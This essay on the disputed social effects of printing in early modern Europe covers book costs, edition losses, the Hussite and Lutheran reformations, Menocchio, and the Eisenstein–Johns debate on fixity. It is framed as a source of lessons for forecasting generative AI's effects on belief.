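# What the disputed history of printing's social effects teaches about forecasting AI's effects on belief

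## Printing in Europe after 1450 and the effects claimed for it

Printing with movable metal type began in Europe around 1450 in Mainz, Germany, where Johannes Gutenberg worked out how to cast letters in quantity, lock them into pages and press them onto paper. Fifty years later, about two hundred European cities had a press, and books cost roughly a third of what they had before. Historians have since credited printing with, or blamed it for, much of what happened in Europe over the next two centuries.

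Three of these claims concern what people believed. The first is that printing caused the Protestant Reformation by spreading Martin Luther's attack on the Catholic Church too quickly and widely for any authority to contain. The second is that printed manuals set off the European witch persecutions by teaching judges to see witches as an organised conspiracy in league with the devil. The third is that printing gave rise to modern science because identical texts, tables and diagrams let scholars in distant cities check one another's work. Few specialists would accept any of these claims in such a simple form. The American historian Elizabeth Eisenstein, whose 1979 work made the subject a field of its own, argues that printing played a large part in both the Reformation and the rise of science, but in *The Printing Revolution in Early Modern Europe* (2005) she calls it "an agent, not the agent"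 of change.

People now cite the three claims to predict what generative AI will do to public belief. Generative AI means systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request, including conversational assistants. The predictions concern its epistemic impact, which means a change in what people believe, how they come to believe it, or whom they trust to tell them. Printing would have had an epistemic impact on a sixteenth-century townsman if it led him to stop believing in purgatory, or to keep believing in it but turn to a pamphlet for guidance instead of his priest.

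### Books before the press

Europe already had a growing book trade in 1450. *Charting the "Rise of the West"* (Buringh and Van Zanden, 2009) estimates that the output of manuscripts and printed books in Western Europe grew by an average of about one percent a year from the sixth to the eighteenth century. Monasteries mattered most in the early centuries. By the later Middle Ages, most demand came from universities and laypeople, and workshops of paid scribes copied books for them. A figure from the economic historian Gregory Clark, reproduced by Our World in Data, puts a copyist's output at about 3,000 words of plain text a day, so a single Bible took well over four months.

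Most Europeans could not read. They heard texts in sermons and proclamations or from a neighbour who read aloud, and even pupils learning Latin often worked from dictation. In the early 1500s, half a century after Gutenberg, Thomas Platter wandered across Europe as a poor boy. He later became a schoolmaster and printer, and he remembered a school where nine teachers lectured in the same room at the same hour and nobody had a printed book. The teachers dictated the text before they explained it, and the older pupils went home with thick volumes of notes. The economist Jeremiah Dittmar quotes Platter's memoir in *Information Technology and Economic Change* (2011), a study of printing and city growth.

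It is hard to say how many people could read. According to Our World in Data's summary of *Charting the "Rise of the West"*, Buringh and Van Zanden estimated literacy rates from book consumption per head, using book prices and an assumption about how strongly buyers respond to price. Citing those rates as evidence that cheap books taught people to read is therefore circular.

The Church, which printing supposedly undermined, paid for a fair part of the new trade's early output. *Printing and Protestants* (Rubin 2012) lists ordinances, papal bulls, works of popular piety, propaganda for a crusade against the Turks, and indulgences, the certificates remitting punishment for sin that Luther later attacked. Churches damaged in war ordered new service books, and some monasteries gave printers room to work. Universities were the other steady market. Two professors at the Sorbonne set up the first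 press in Paris as a noncommercial venture.

### What Gutenberg's process did

A scribe had to write out every copy of a text by hand, whereas a printer did most of the skilled work only once. In the method that became standard, a craftsman cut a letter in relief on a steel punch and struck the punch into softer metal to make a matrix. He then fitted the matrix into a hand-held mould and poured in molten alloy to cast a piece of type, repeating this last step for as many pieces as he wanted. A compositor arranged the type into pages, and pressmen inked the pages and printed sheet after sheet. Afterwards the type went back into its case for the next job. The copies printed from one setting of type are called an edition, and their number is the print run.

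Each ingredient had to suit the others. The metal had to be hard but not brittle and keep its shape as it cooled, which took a precise mixture of lead, tin and antimony. The ink had to be oily enough to cling to metal. Papermaking had been imported earlier, with mills working in Islamic Spain and Sicily by the tenth century, but it reached Germany only between 1390 and 1450. Gutenberg may not have developed the whole system himself. Dittmar cites a computer analysis that found hundreds of variants of each letter in a papal bull Gutenberg printed in 1456, which suggests that he was still casting only a few letters at a time and that other printers completed the system.

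Printers in Asia used movable type before Gutenberg did. Chinese printers had carved whole pages into woodblocks for centuries when Bi Sheng made type from baked clay in the 1040s, and Koreans printed a Buddhist book with metal type in 1377. Type did not cause a Reformation in either country, which counts against the idea that it transforms belief by itself. But the comparison is imperfect, because a Chinese printer needed thousands of different characters where Gutenberg needed a few hundred, so woodblocks often remained the better tool. Eisenstein confines her argument to Western Europe.

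### Cost and spread

A complete set of printing equipment cost as much as a craftsman earned in four to ten years. Dittmar bases that range on bequests from the early 1500s, which value a printing shop at 250 to 600 livres. Printers also had to buy paper, and they recovered their money only as copies sold, so most needed a backer. They did not need anyone's permission, because the trade was too new for the guilds to have rules about it and governments took little interest at first.

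The bigger obstacle was know-how. When one of Gutenberg's early partners died, Gutenberg sent a servant to the dead man's house to take a press apart before the heirs could get hold of it. The earliest known published instructions for casting type date from 1540. Until then the technique travelled with the people who had learned it, and nearly all the printers who founded presses before 1500 were Germans, most of them former apprentices of the Mainz workshops or pupils of those apprentices. Cities near Mainz were more likely to get a press early. Luck also played a part, since some printers wandered until they met a patron.

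By 1500, presses had operated in 205 cities by Dittmar's count, including 56 in what is now Italy, 40 in Germany, 39 in France and 3 in England. Those cities make up about 11 percent of the places in Dittmar's data, and 40 of Europe's 100 largest cities still had no press in 1500. Rubin, following older histories, describes the press as in nearly universal use across Western Europe by 1480, which is true if one counts countries but misleading about towns.

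A town without a press could buy books from elsewhere, but transport raised the price. Contracts from the late 1500s between printers in Lyon and Poitiers allowed a 20 percent mark-up to cover a journey of some 360 kilometres. Printers therefore often found it easier to reprint a successful text than to import it, and a book could spread across Europe without its author or first publisher having any say.

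### How much the presses printed

The British Library's *Incunabula Short Title Catalogue*, a database of surviving European editions printed before 1501, listed 30,596 editions in October 2024, including some that cataloguers had wrongly dated to the fifteenth century. In a preliminary draft, *New Media and Market Structure*, Dittmar and Seabold (2017) assembled records of more than 295,000 publications from 1454 to 1600.

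These counts include only editions that librarians know about, and many others have vanished. In a chapter of Bruni and Pettegree's (2016) collection *Lost Books*, Jonathan Green and Frank McIntyre estimate the losses with a method ecologists use to estimate how many species remain unseen. If a survey of butterflies finds many species only once, it has probably missed many more. Nearly a quarter of fifteenth-century editions survive in a single copy. Green and McIntyre extend the curve from editions with several copies, through those with two and one, down to zero. They estimate that about 42,500 editions were printed, against some 28,700 known when they wrote. They put the loss rate at 31 percent, with a margin of error of about one percentage point, but that margin holds only if they have chosen the right curve.

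Other evidence in the same volume gives very different loss rates. Scholars can identify all but five to ten percent of the titles in the book lists that German printers advertised. The account book of the Ripoli press, which worked in a Florentine nunnery, shows that about half of what it printed has disappeared. Advertisements probably favoured substantial books, while the Ripoli press relied largely on cheap and topical work.

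The losses are uneven, which matters for any argument about belief. Green and McIntyre estimate them at 15 percent for folios, the largest books, and 60 percent for broadsides, the single sheets that carried news, prayers and official notices. Andrew Pettegree suggests in his introduction that the books in the best condition today may be the ones people used least. A historian who judges from what libraries hold will overrate Latin reference works and underrate what ordinary buyers read or heard.

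Estimates of copies are even less certain than counts of editions, because most print runs are unknown. Dittmar and Seabold have print-run figures for only several hundred of their 295,000 publications. Estimates of fifteenth-century output that multiply the number of editions by an assumed typical run range from eight million to more than twenty million pieces. The bibliographer Eric White considers these totals irreconcilable. His census of print runs appears in *Incunabula Bibliography*, a guide from CERL, a consortium of European research libraries. The University of Oxford's *What was printed in the 15th century?* puts the number of surviving copies at about 500,000, which would be between about 2% and 6% of those printed.

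The comparison with manuscripts has the same problem. A study in *Science* applied the butterfly method to medieval stories in several European languages and estimated that over 90% of medieval manuscripts have been lost (Hyperallergic, *Over 90% of Medieval Manuscripts Have Been Lost, Study Says*). Still, no plausible correction for these losses removes the jump in output. Buringh and Van Zanden, quoted by Our World in Data, estimate that some three million books were produced in 1550 alone, more than all the manuscripts produced in the fourteenth century.

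### What happened to prices

Published estimates of the fall in book prices range from two-thirds to 85 percent, and much of the difference arises because the series end at different dates. Dutch data show a fall of two-thirds between 1450 and 1500, and English data show a fall of 75 percent by 1530. Rubin's 85 percent also includes the effects of cheaper paper and better ink. In an article for LSE Business Review, Dittmar and the data scientist Skipper Seabold found that prices fell by 2.4 percent a year for more than a century, which compounds to about 70 percent after fifty years and 91 percent after a hundred. Part of that drop reflects plainer books. After adjusting for content and format, they found a fall of 1.7 percent a year, or 82 percent over a century.

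A much larger estimate, from Our World in Data, is that printing made a book 341 times cheaper. It compares the three florins the Ripoli press charged for a job that yielded 1,025 copies of Plato's dialogues with the one florin a scribe charged for a single copy. Dittmar and Seabold treat the three florins as the fixed cost of setting each twenty pages in type. On that reading, the ratio leaves out the paper, which a printer had to buy for every copy, and is a poor guide to what a customer paid. These figures still show that the saving depended on the number of copies sold. Setting the pages cost as much as three handwritten copies, so a printer gained almost nothing with four buyers but a great deal with a thousand.

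How sharply all this broke with the past is less certain. The fall in book prices after 1450 is well documented, but there is little good evidence of the trend before it. *Historic trends in book production*, from AI Impacts, a research group that studies past technologies to inform AI forecasting, treats the early price data as too sparse to be meaningful.

Competition between printers, as well as machinery, made books cheaper. Dittmar and Seabold found in their LSE article that when one more printing firm entered a city's market, book prices there fell by 25 percent. They also describe a gradual shift away from Latin, the language of nearly all the earliest printed books. By the late 1500s, both popular and scholarly authors were publishing in the languages people spoke at home.

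### The dates

| Date | Event | Years after 1450 |
|---|---|---|
| c. 1450 | Gutenberg prints with movable type in Mainz | 0 |
| 1486/87 | First edition of the *Malleus maleficarum* ("Hammer of Witches"), a manual for witch-hunters by the inquisitor Heinrich Institoris | 36–37 |
| 1517 | Luther issues his Ninety-five Theses against indulgences | 67 |
| 1543 | Copernicus publishes his argument that the Earth goes round the Sun | 93 |
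| c. 1560–1630 | Witch trials reach their height | 110–180 |
| 1665 | The first scientific journals appear in Paris and London | 215 |

Delays this long do not rule out a causal link. Books became cheaper gradually. At the rate Dittmar and Seabold found, a book in 1517 cost about a fifth of its 1450 price, so cheap books were available to Luther's public but not to Gutenberg's first customers. But the longer the delay, the more other causes are possible. The *Malleus* had been in print for more than seventy years when the worst of the witch trials began, and anyone who blames it for them has to explain that delay. For science, even the length of the delay is unclear, because it could be measured to Copernicus's book or to the first journals, which appeared 122 years later.

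## What it means to say that printing changed beliefs, and what can be measured

The sentence "printing caused the Reformation" can mean at least five different things, and evidence against one of them may not touch the others.

| What "printing caused X" can mean | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| X could not have happened without printing | A case of X without printing |
| Printing made X more likely | X succeeding as often without printing as with it |
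| Printing made X faster or wider | Similar movements spreading as quickly and as far without it |
| Printing decided where X happened | Places with and without presses turning out alike |
| Printing was merely the channel X used | X failing or shrinking where people had only other channels |

Bohemia, in what is now the Czech Republic, is a good place to test these claims because a large movement there defied the Catholic Church decades before Gutenberg had a press.

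### The Hussites

The subtitle of Pavel Soukup's *Der Hussitismus* (2021) translates as "a reformation without printing". Jan Hus taught at the university in Prague and from 1402 preached in Czech at the city's Bethlehem Chapel. He attacked indulgences and the wealth of the clergy, and in 1415 a church council at Constance had him burned as a heretic. His followers wanted laypeople to receive the wine as well as the bread at communion. In 1419 an alliance of the university, the towns and the nobility refused to accept Sigismund of Luxembourg as king, and Hussite armies then drove back a series of crusades. In 1436 a church council at Basel agreed that Hussite priests could give laypeople the wine.

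It is debatable whether this was a break with Rome, since the agreement of 1436 kept the moderate Hussites formally inside the Church. Soukup notes in *The Hopes and Restraints of Religious Rebellion* that some historians class the movement as the last medieval heresy and others as part of a first Reformation, depending on how far they think it succeeded. The Unity of Brethren, a smaller group founded in 1457, is a clearer case. It completed its separation from the Catholic Church in 1467 and had its own bishop, according to Církev.cz's *The Hussite Movement and the Reformation*. The first printed New Testament in Czech appeared eight years after that separation, in 1475.

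The Hussites sustained a popular revolt against Rome without printing, so a lasting revolt did not need it. A revolt across half of Europe may have, and the Hussite case cannot settle that. Whether an outcome needed printing depends heavily on how narrowly one describes the outcome. If "the Reformation" includes the many printed pamphlets, then it required printing by definition, and saying so is uninformative.

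One success without printing also doesn't show that printing left the odds of success unchanged. Christianity Today's *Preaching From the Print Shop* (1992) suggests that the ideas of two earlier reformers, Hus and the English theologian John Wycliffe, travelled less far than Luther's because the two men had no presses. But reformers with presses failed too. In the 1490s the Florentine preacher Girolamo Savonarola had his sermons printed almost as soon as he gave them, and Florence executed him in 1498. Of these four reformers, only Hus, who had no press, and Luther, who did, left lasting national movements. Four famous cases are far too few to estimate odds from, and they differ in much besides printing.

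They also differ in what counts as success. Christianity Today asks whether Luther would have survived without the press. *The Difference Between Luther and Hus*, an opinion piece in The American Conservative, argues that printing widened Luther's reach but did nothing to keep him alive. It cites Thomas Cranmer, the English archbishop who had access to a press and was still burned at the stake. That seems right as far as it goes, but a reformer's survival and the spread of his ideas are separate outcomes, and printing could have mattered greatly to one and hardly at all to the other.

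The Hussite reformers in Prague found an audience surprisingly quickly, even far out in the countryside, as Rychterová describes in *Die Verbrennung von Johannes Hus als europäisches Ereignis* ("The burning of Jan Hus as a European event"). A former ally who had turned against Hus reported that eighty scribes in the Bethlehem Chapel had taken down Hus's treatise on the Church from a single dictation. Even if that were true, they would have needed about sixteen such sessions to match one ordinary pamphlet edition of the early 1500s, which ran to some 1,250 copies. Rychterová doubts the number because the former ally wanted to make Hus's supporters look like a large band of conspirators, and because an admirer of an earlier Prague preacher had told a similar story with two or three hundred copyists.

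Within about two months of the Ninety-five Theses, presses had issued Luther's work in five cities, from Wittenberg to Basel. Hübner (2024) describes in *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* how the Hussites sent manifestos in several languages to win sympathisers in neighbouring countries, yet their movement remained mostly Bohemian and Moravian. The lack of presses may explain part of this. But Hübner also calls the movement Czech-centred, and Luther wrote in a language spoken across dozens of territories, so some of the difference in reach would probably have existed without printing.

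The Hussite revolt began before Europe had printing presses, so they did not determine where it took place. Rychterová points to the university in Prague, which had drawn in nearly all the region's scholars and left no rival centre. The same group of people became central to debate about church reform, the education of the clergy and the care of ordinary parishioners. In this account, the argument in Prague differed little from arguments elsewhere in Europe until about 1410. The fight over indulgences, the demand that laypeople receive the wine at communion and Hus's death then gave a common cause to people who would never follow a university debate.

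The Hussites also spread their ideas in many other ways. During the quarrel over indulgences in 1412, a student dressed as a prostitute rode through Prague and offered mock papal documents to the crowd. Fudge (1993), in *Art and Propaganda in Hussite Bohemia*, describes paired pictures on the walls of the Bethlehem Chapel, with Christ carrying his cross in one and the pope on horseback in the other. After a victory over Sigismund's crusaders, a priest wrote a song for children to sing in the streets about God chasing the invaders away. Reading Religion's *Preachers, Partisans, and Rebellious Religion*, on a book by the historian Marcela Perett, also describes poems, letters and tracts in Czech, and university masters who told laypeople to make up their own minds. Luther's supporters could have used all of these, so even without their pamphlets, other media would have had some of the same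 effects.

### Comparing what happened with what would have happened

A causal effect is the difference between an outcome with the cause and the same outcome without it. If 40 percent of a town's people became Protestant, and 10 percent would have done so if nobody had invented printing, then the effect of printing on that town was 30 percentage points. Historical records can show the 40 percent but not the 10 percent, which is a counterfactual, meaning what would have happened without the supposed cause. Historians have to estimate it from other evidence.

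The obvious method is to find another town that had no press. Suppose there are two imaginary cities, A with a press and B without one. The table shows the share of Protestants in each, first without printing and then as things actually turned out. A historian sees only the two columns headed "actual".

| | A without printing | A actual | B without printing | B actual | Observed gap (A minus B) | True effect in each city |
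|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pamphlets travel | 10% | 40% | 10% | 40% | 0 points | 30 points |
| Printers follow demand | 40% | 40% | 10% | 10% | 30 points | 0 points |
| Both happen | 30% | 50% | 10% | 30% | 20 points | 20 points |

In the top row, merchants carry A's pamphlets to B, where they convert just as many people. Printing has changed both cities greatly, but comparing them shows no effect. In the middle row, the pamphlets convert nobody. Many people in A were already angry with the clergy, and a printer settled there because they would buy his books. A historian comparing the cities would therefore attribute to the press a difference that existed before it arrived. In the bottom row, the gap equals the true effect of 20 points, but a historian who reported that figure would be right only by coincidence, because the whole gap comes from the difference in earlier demand.

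There is evidence of both problems. Zhao (2023), in *Rethinking "Distance From"*, traced 357 of Luther's pamphlets through a sample of surviving editions and found that more than half appeared in more than one city. Most of these appeared both within 400 kilometres of Wittenberg, a radius that reaches almost to the borders of modern Germany, and farther away. Of those, 83 percent appeared inside and outside that radius in the same year, and the average lag was about a month. The lag is approximate because the records give only the year of printing, but it is hard to find a town that the new ideas had not reached.

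Dittmar and Seabold give more weight to distance, and argue that because books were expensive to move, local printing still mattered for local access to ideas. Their findings and Zhao's may be compatible, since Zhao measures when a text first arrived somewhere, while Dittmar and Seabold are concerned with how much of it people could afford. If both are right, a comparison of cities would capture only part of printing's effect. Dittmar and Seabold also report that people normally took a text to be printed in a city where it was likely to sell, which is the problem in the middle row.

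Economists try to address this second problem with instrumental variables, which are factors that affected a city's access to printing but could not have influenced its religion in any other way. Even a perfect instrument would not solve the first problem, because it can show whether a press made A different from B but cannot measure a change that A and B shared. Measuring that would require comparing the whole of Europe with a similar continent that had no presses, or Europe after 1450 with Europe before. Comparing Luther with Hus is a before-and-after comparison, so it cannot by itself separate the effect of printing from everything else that changed in the hundred years between them.

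### From the press to the reader's mind

Four steps lead from a printing shop to a change in religion. Somebody produces a text (production), it reaches people (exposure), they accept it (belief), and they act on it (behaviour). Suppose a printer makes 1,000 copies of a pamphlet, each copy reaches two people, one in twenty of them is persuaded, and one in four of the persuaded acts on it. Then 25 people act because of the pamphlet. If each of those four numbers could be as low as half or as high as double the value assumed here, the total could be anywhere from about two people to 400.

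Historians know most about production. Short-title catalogues, such as the British Library's, give the date, place and printer of hundreds of thousands of editions. The largest for this period is the Universal Short Title Catalogue (USTC). The main weakness of these catalogues is survival bias, which arises because some kinds of text were more likely to survive than others. Suppose printers had issued a hundred editions of broadsides, which were cheap single sheets, and a hundred of folios. At the loss rates Green and McIntyre estimated, a catalogue would now list 40 broadsides and 85 folios, so broadsides would seem to be about a third of the output instead of half.

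Religion also affected which publications survived. Zhao reasons that Protestant territories treated Protestant publications better. If so, a Catholic town whose officials burned Luther's pamphlets now appears to have printed fewer of them than it did, and printing looks more closely tied to Protestantism than it was.

Printers sometimes used a false imprint, a title page that gives the wrong place or printer, usually to protect the real printer or to improve sales. In 1584 the London printer John Wolfe published Machiavelli in Italian with Palermo on the title page. Bibliographers can often identify such books by comparing the type and ornaments with those in a printer's other work, but they first need a reason to suspect the imprint. Printers had the strongest reason to lie about controversial books, which matter most to the history of belief.

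Most print runs are unknown, so counting editions also treats a run of 300 copies the same as a run of 3,000. Reprints help a little. Resetting the type cost money, so a second edition is fair evidence that the first had sold.

A sale doesn't show that anyone read the book. To study exposure, historians use inventories, the lists of possessions that officials drew up when somebody died. These show who owned books, but a clerk might write only "some small books", and a pamphlet that had fallen apart after passing through ten hands would not be listed. Purchase records are rarer. Dittmar and Seabold use those of Christopher Columbus's son, who bought books in some forty cities and built one of the great libraries of the century. His records are excellent evidence of prices, but they don't show which books he read. Nobody could read everything in a library of that size, and many people with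 smaller collections also owned books they never opened.

Reading aloud creates the opposite error, because one copy could reach everyone in a tavern. Some historians think that Reformation ideas spread mainly by conversation, preaching and public reading. Zhao therefore treats the date when a city first printed Luther as the latest date his ideas could have arrived there. The earliest English publication connected with Luther in the USTC is a sermon against him, which Bishop John Fisher published in 1521. Fisher probably wouldn't have attacked Luther in English unless his readers had already heard of him.

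Belief leaves the poorest records. Some readers wrote notes in the margins of their books, and historians of science have searched surviving copies of Copernicus's book for them. These notes come from people who could write, owned the book and tended to argue with it. Court records include the words of humbler people, but those people were answering a judge's questions, often in fear of their lives.

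Chronicles can be worse evidence of what people believed. A moderate Hussite chronicler wrote that in 1421 a group of women in Prague marched on the city council with a written petition against two radical priests, argued their case and made the councillors flee. He gives the whole petition in Czech, though it may not show what ordinary women believed. Rychterová does not rule out a real protest, but she points out that the women defend the chronicler's own side in a dispute among scholars, and that he may have written the scene he wished had happened. She is also wary of reports that simple Hussite women could read and debate theology, because some came from opponents who meant to insult scholars by putting them on the same level as uneducated women.

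Behaviour is easier to observe than belief. Dittmar and Seabold use the Reformation laws that German cities adopted in the sixteenth century, which are public and dated. But a law records only what a council decided. Councillors might have voted for reform because they believed in it, feared a riot or wanted control of church property. A townsman who went to the new service might have privately missed the old one.

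Production and behaviour are therefore the steps historians can count, and statistical studies of printing usually connect the two directly. Such a study can show that cities with more Protestant printing more often adopted Protestant laws, and even that the printing helped cause the laws, without showing whose mind changed or why. The evidence is even weaker for the centuries before printing, and Hübner writes that the effects of medieval propaganda can only rarely be demonstrated.

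### The miller who read for himself

Historians can examine in some detail the mind of a reader named Domenico Scandella, known as Menocchio, a miller from Friuli in north-eastern Italy. The Roman Inquisition tried him twice for heresy in the late sixteenth century and then had him burned. In *The Cheese and the Worms*, the Italian historian Carlo Ginzburg (1980) used the trial records to work out what Menocchio had read and how he had interpreted it.

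Menocchio told the inquisitors that the world had begun as a chaos of earth, air, water and fire mixed together. A mass formed out of it, he said, as cheese forms from milk, and the worms that appeared in the mass were the angels, God among them. None of the books he is known to have read contains this account. Those books, many of them borrowed, included an Italian Bible, a collection of saints' lives, Boccaccio's *Decameron* and the travels of John Mandeville, a popular account of real and imaginary countries.

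The inquisitors' records let Ginzburg compare Menocchio's words with the passages he was remembering. Mandeville describes an island whose people think the soul is mortal. Menocchio concluded from this that the soul dies with the body, reasoning that different nations believe different things. From a well-known religious poem he drew the rule that loving one's neighbour matters more than loving God. History Today's *'The Cheese and the Worms' by Carlo Ginzburg review* attributes this reading to a peasant culture that valued neighbourliness above piety. Ginzburg concludes that "the encounter between the printed page and oral culture", not the book by itself, made the mixture explosive.

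In Ginzburg's view, printing did matter to Menocchio, because it put books within a miller's reach and gave him words for ideas he might otherwise have been unable to express. But no one could have predicted those ideas from the books. Dittmar and Seabold classify religious publications as Protestant or Catholic by the language their authors use. This method is sensible for thousands of editions, but it would presumably classify the saints' lives as Catholic, and so count Menocchio's reading of them as exposure to orthodox belief.

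We cannot know how many readers were like him. We know about him because he kept talking about his opinions, even after his first trial. A miller who read the same books and quietly agreed with his priest would have left no trace. The list of books he read is also incomplete, because the officials who arrested him found several books but did not record the titles, as none was prohibited. Ginzburg traces the cheese and the worms to a very old peasant tradition, but the evidence for it is thin, and later scholars have complained that Ginzburg passed over other leads in the testimony. The weaker conclusion, that a reader could take from a printed book something its author never meant, does not depend on that tradition.

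### Technology, users and institutions

If readers could do this, the effects of printing are harder to deduce from the nature of the press. Technological determinism is the view that a technology's own properties largely settle its social effects, whoever uses it. A determinist would say that once anyone could make a thousand cheap copies of a text, the Church was bound to lose control of doctrine eventually. The rival view is that users and institutions shape the effects. The same press could print indulgences for a bishop one month and attacks on indulgences the next, and the effects depended on who paid, who read and who could stop them.

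If determinism is right, the press should have had broadly similar effects wherever it went, whereas if the institutional view is right, the effects should have varied with local politics. According to *Utraquism and Book Printing (until ca. 1526)* (2021), the burghers and lesser nobles who bought early printed books in Bohemia kept an outlook tied to the Middle Ages until the political situation changed after a war in 1547. The New Testament had appeared in Czech some seventy years earlier. This favours the institutional view, though an "outlook" is hard to measure. A determinist could reply that the press simply takes seventy years to work, but without some limit on the delay, no evidence could count against the theory.

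Historians who reject determinism still disagree about how much the press changed. Leidulf Melve, who studies medieval public debate, argues that no debate in the Middle Ages became fully public, mainly because only printing could bring separate audiences into the same debate. Rychterová replies that the Hussite controversy and the Council of Basel had many of the features that Melve finds only in Luther's time, although she thinks the question can't be settled until scholars have edited more of the sources. She thinks fifteenth-century habits of communication shaped printing at first, and that printing began to transform them only decades later. Melve also thinks the change was more gradual than historians once claimed, so the two disagree less than it first appears.

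Some of the dispute may have no answer as people usually frame it. Suppose a press raises the share of Protestants by 30 percentage points in towns whose councils tolerate the new preachers but has no effect in towns whose councils arrest them, and that tolerance has no effect without a press. Then the press and the council's tolerance are both causes, but historians can't divide the 30 points between them because neither has any effect alone. A historian who studied only tolerant towns would attribute the whole increase to the press, while one who studied only towns with presses would attribute it to the councils.

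## Eisenstein and Johns on whether print itself makes texts reliable

Historians' debate over how much to credit the press, and how much the people around it, has mainly been about whether printing itself makes texts reliable. Eisenstein (1979), in *The Printing Press as an Agent of Change*, argued that it does, because print keeps a text the same across copies and over time, a power she called fixity. Johns (1998) replied that early printed books were not inherently fixed, and that printers, guilds and learned societies had to work for a long time before readers could trust them. On Eisenstein's account, a society that adopts printing can expect more dependable knowledge to follow, while on Johns's account it can expect more printed material, whose reliability depends on what people do with it.

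### From more books to a new kind of learning

Eisenstein took up the subject in the 1960s, after reading the Canadian literary scholar Marshall McLuhan, who had made sweeping claims about print and the human mind. She thought them "oracular", but when she looked for a sober account of what printing had changed, she could not find a single book or even a long article.

Eisenstein's own argument begins with quantity. In an early version, *Some Conjectures about the Impact of Printing on Western Society and Thought* (1968), she reckoned that a hard-working copyist produced two books in a little under a year. Ten copyists would have needed that long to make the twenty books that the clerk in Chaucer's *Canterbury Tales* longed for. She compared this with an older estimate that 268 printers in Venice produced two million volumes in the last two decades of the fifteenth century, or about 370 volumes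 per printer per year. The comparison overstates the press's advantage, because a copyist worked alone and a printer had employees. But even if every shop had ten workers, each of them accounted for about eighteen times as many books as a copyist did.

Eisenstein was at least as interested in how print brought many texts to one reader as in how it brought one text to many readers. A scholar who once had to travel between libraries could now compare rival authorities side by side and see that they disagreed. Some historians had pointed out that early printers mostly reissued old works, and concluded that printing did little for new theories. Eisenstein answered that new theories could come from comparing the old works. For example, printers issued ancient and medieval maps that contradicted each other, which gave people a reason to work out which were right.

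Eisenstein's next premise is that print standardised texts, and she stated it more carefully than her critics sometimes allowed. She knew that copies of the same early edition could differ and that printers issued countless lists of errata. She thought these lists showed a new ability, because an author could tell scattered readers that a certain word on a certain page was wrong only if all their copies had that word on that page. Jerome, who translated the Bible into Latin around the year 400, could not do this. Printing also standardised errors. In 1631 the printers of an English Bible left the word "not" out of the commandment against adultery and were fined.

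Print could make texts more reliable even if printers were no more careful than scribes. Suppose that anyone who copies a long book makes fifty new mistakes. If ten scribes each work from the previous scribe's copy, the tenth copy has about five hundred mistakes. A printer who sets the book once and prints a thousand copies makes only fifty, and they are the same in every copy. A reader who notices one can write to the printer, who can correct it in the next edition. The advantage comes from copying the text fewer times and from everyone having the same mistakes. It would disappear if ten printers each reprinted the previous one's edition without checking it.

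Fixity also covers survival. A printed copy was no safer than a manuscript, but printing preserved texts by multiplying them. If each copy of a book independently had a 3 percent chance of lasting until today, a text in five manuscripts would have an 86 percent chance of vanishing, and one printed in 300 copies would have a chance of about one in nine thousand. Green and McIntyre's estimates of heavy losses show that this calculation is badly wrong. The fates of copies were not independent, because people often used up or threw away a whole edition. Printing gave a text many chances to survive, but its survival still depended on whether owners chose to keep it.

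The final step in the argument is that preserving knowledge made it easier to advance. Duffy (2000), in *The Unacknowledged Revolution*, explains that scholars in the age of scribes spent most of their energy finding and recopying what earlier people had known. Because texts decayed, it was reasonable to think that the ancients had understood the world better and that their knowledge had since been scattered. Printing reversed this expectation because, once the old works were safe, scholars could revise them and add observations from distant readers to each new edition. In a passage reproduced in Working Library's *Typographical fixity*, Eisenstein calls fixity "a basic prerequisite for the rapid advancement of learning".

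Eisenstein applied her argument about print to three movements. Earlier revivals of classical learning had faded, and she thought the Italian Renaissance lasted because it coincided with the press. In religion, scholars set out to recover a purer Bible but kept finding inconsistencies they could not resolve. In science, readers could compare the old authorities with one another and with nature. In a 1977 lecture, which Williams (2004) quotes in *Analytical Intellectual Biography of Elizabeth L. Eisenstein*, she stated her conclusion modestly, saying that printing "ought to be considered among the causes" of the Reformation and of modern science.

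Eisenstein wrote that printing brought "new forms of mystification" along with enlightenment, and she did not think that better access to texts always made people better informed. Renaissance scholars believed that a collection of mystical writings preserved the wisdom of an ancient Egyptian sage, Hermes Trismegistus. Printers issued fifteen editions of it before 1500 and many more in the next century, before anyone showed that it dated from about the third century AD. Printers also set Egyptian hieroglyphs in type more than three hundred years before anyone could read them, and readers supplied their own meanings.

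### The limits she set

Eisenstein expected critics to accuse her of technological determinism. In her preface, she calls it absurd to reduce the Renaissance, the Reformation and modern science to a change in communications. She says she wants to explain why many causes, "long present, began to interact in new ways". She would have liked to make the early printer the "agent of change" in her title, which would have given Johns less to object to, but she chose the press partly because it would be simpler to catalogue.

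Eisenstein also limited her subject much more than people who cite her tend to remember. Even within Western Europe she drew mostly on French and English examples, and she stopped near the end of the seventeenth century. She mainly studied how people who already read Latin handled written texts. She wrote less about the spread of literacy, and thought that printing affected professors and unlettered craftsmen differently. Her argument is therefore poor support for claims about what printing did to the beliefs of ordinary townspeople.

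Eisenstein took her evidence from other historians. She describes the book as a work of synthesis that rests on "monographic literature not archival research", and admits that she may have relied on some authorities who were out of date or wrong. Working this way let her connect fields that specialists kept apart, but left her with little independent means of checking her sources.

### Complaints from people who knew the early books

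Not all of the first reviews were hostile. In October 1979 the New York Review of Books called Eisenstein's book "a good and important book" and found her claim about science "at least probably true". The reviewer accepted that nobody could write so broad a work from original sources, but wished she had shown more sign of handling early printed books, and was worried that the phrase *Ad Lectorum* appeared five times in two pages. The correct Latin for "to the reader" is *Ad Lectorem*, which any student of the period would have seen at the head of countless prefaces. The slip counts against her scholarship, but it also illustrates her point about errata, since a reviewer could report the mistake to thousands of readers and they would all find it on the same two pages.

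Anthony Grafton, a historian of Renaissance scholarship, was tougher. According to the extracts in Whiki's *Grafton 1980*, a set of reader's notes on his review, he attributed many of Eisenstein's errors and exaggerations to her goals and methods, and thought that facts "tend to be pulled out of shape" by the force of her argument. Paul Needham, a specialist in fifteenth-century printing, made similar objections.

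Grafton's more damaging criticisms concern the world before print, because Eisenstein's case depends on contrasting it with the world after. He argued that she underestimated how stable manuscript texts could be, and that scholars had built large and varied libraries before Gutenberg. If so, some scholars could already compare authorities at one desk. He also doubted that publication changed much for authors. Whether a scribe or a printer was to reproduce the text, a fifteenth-century author prepared a fair copy, or had one made, and handed it over.

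He was also unconvinced that printing houses were the intellectual centres she described. Some were remarkable. According to the New York Review of Books, scholars of so many nations gathered at the house of the Paris printer Robert Estienne that the servants had to learn a little Latin. Duffy, who admires Eisenstein's book, thinks she somewhat idealises such places. We can infer little from Estienne's shop about those that made their living from almanacs and official notices.

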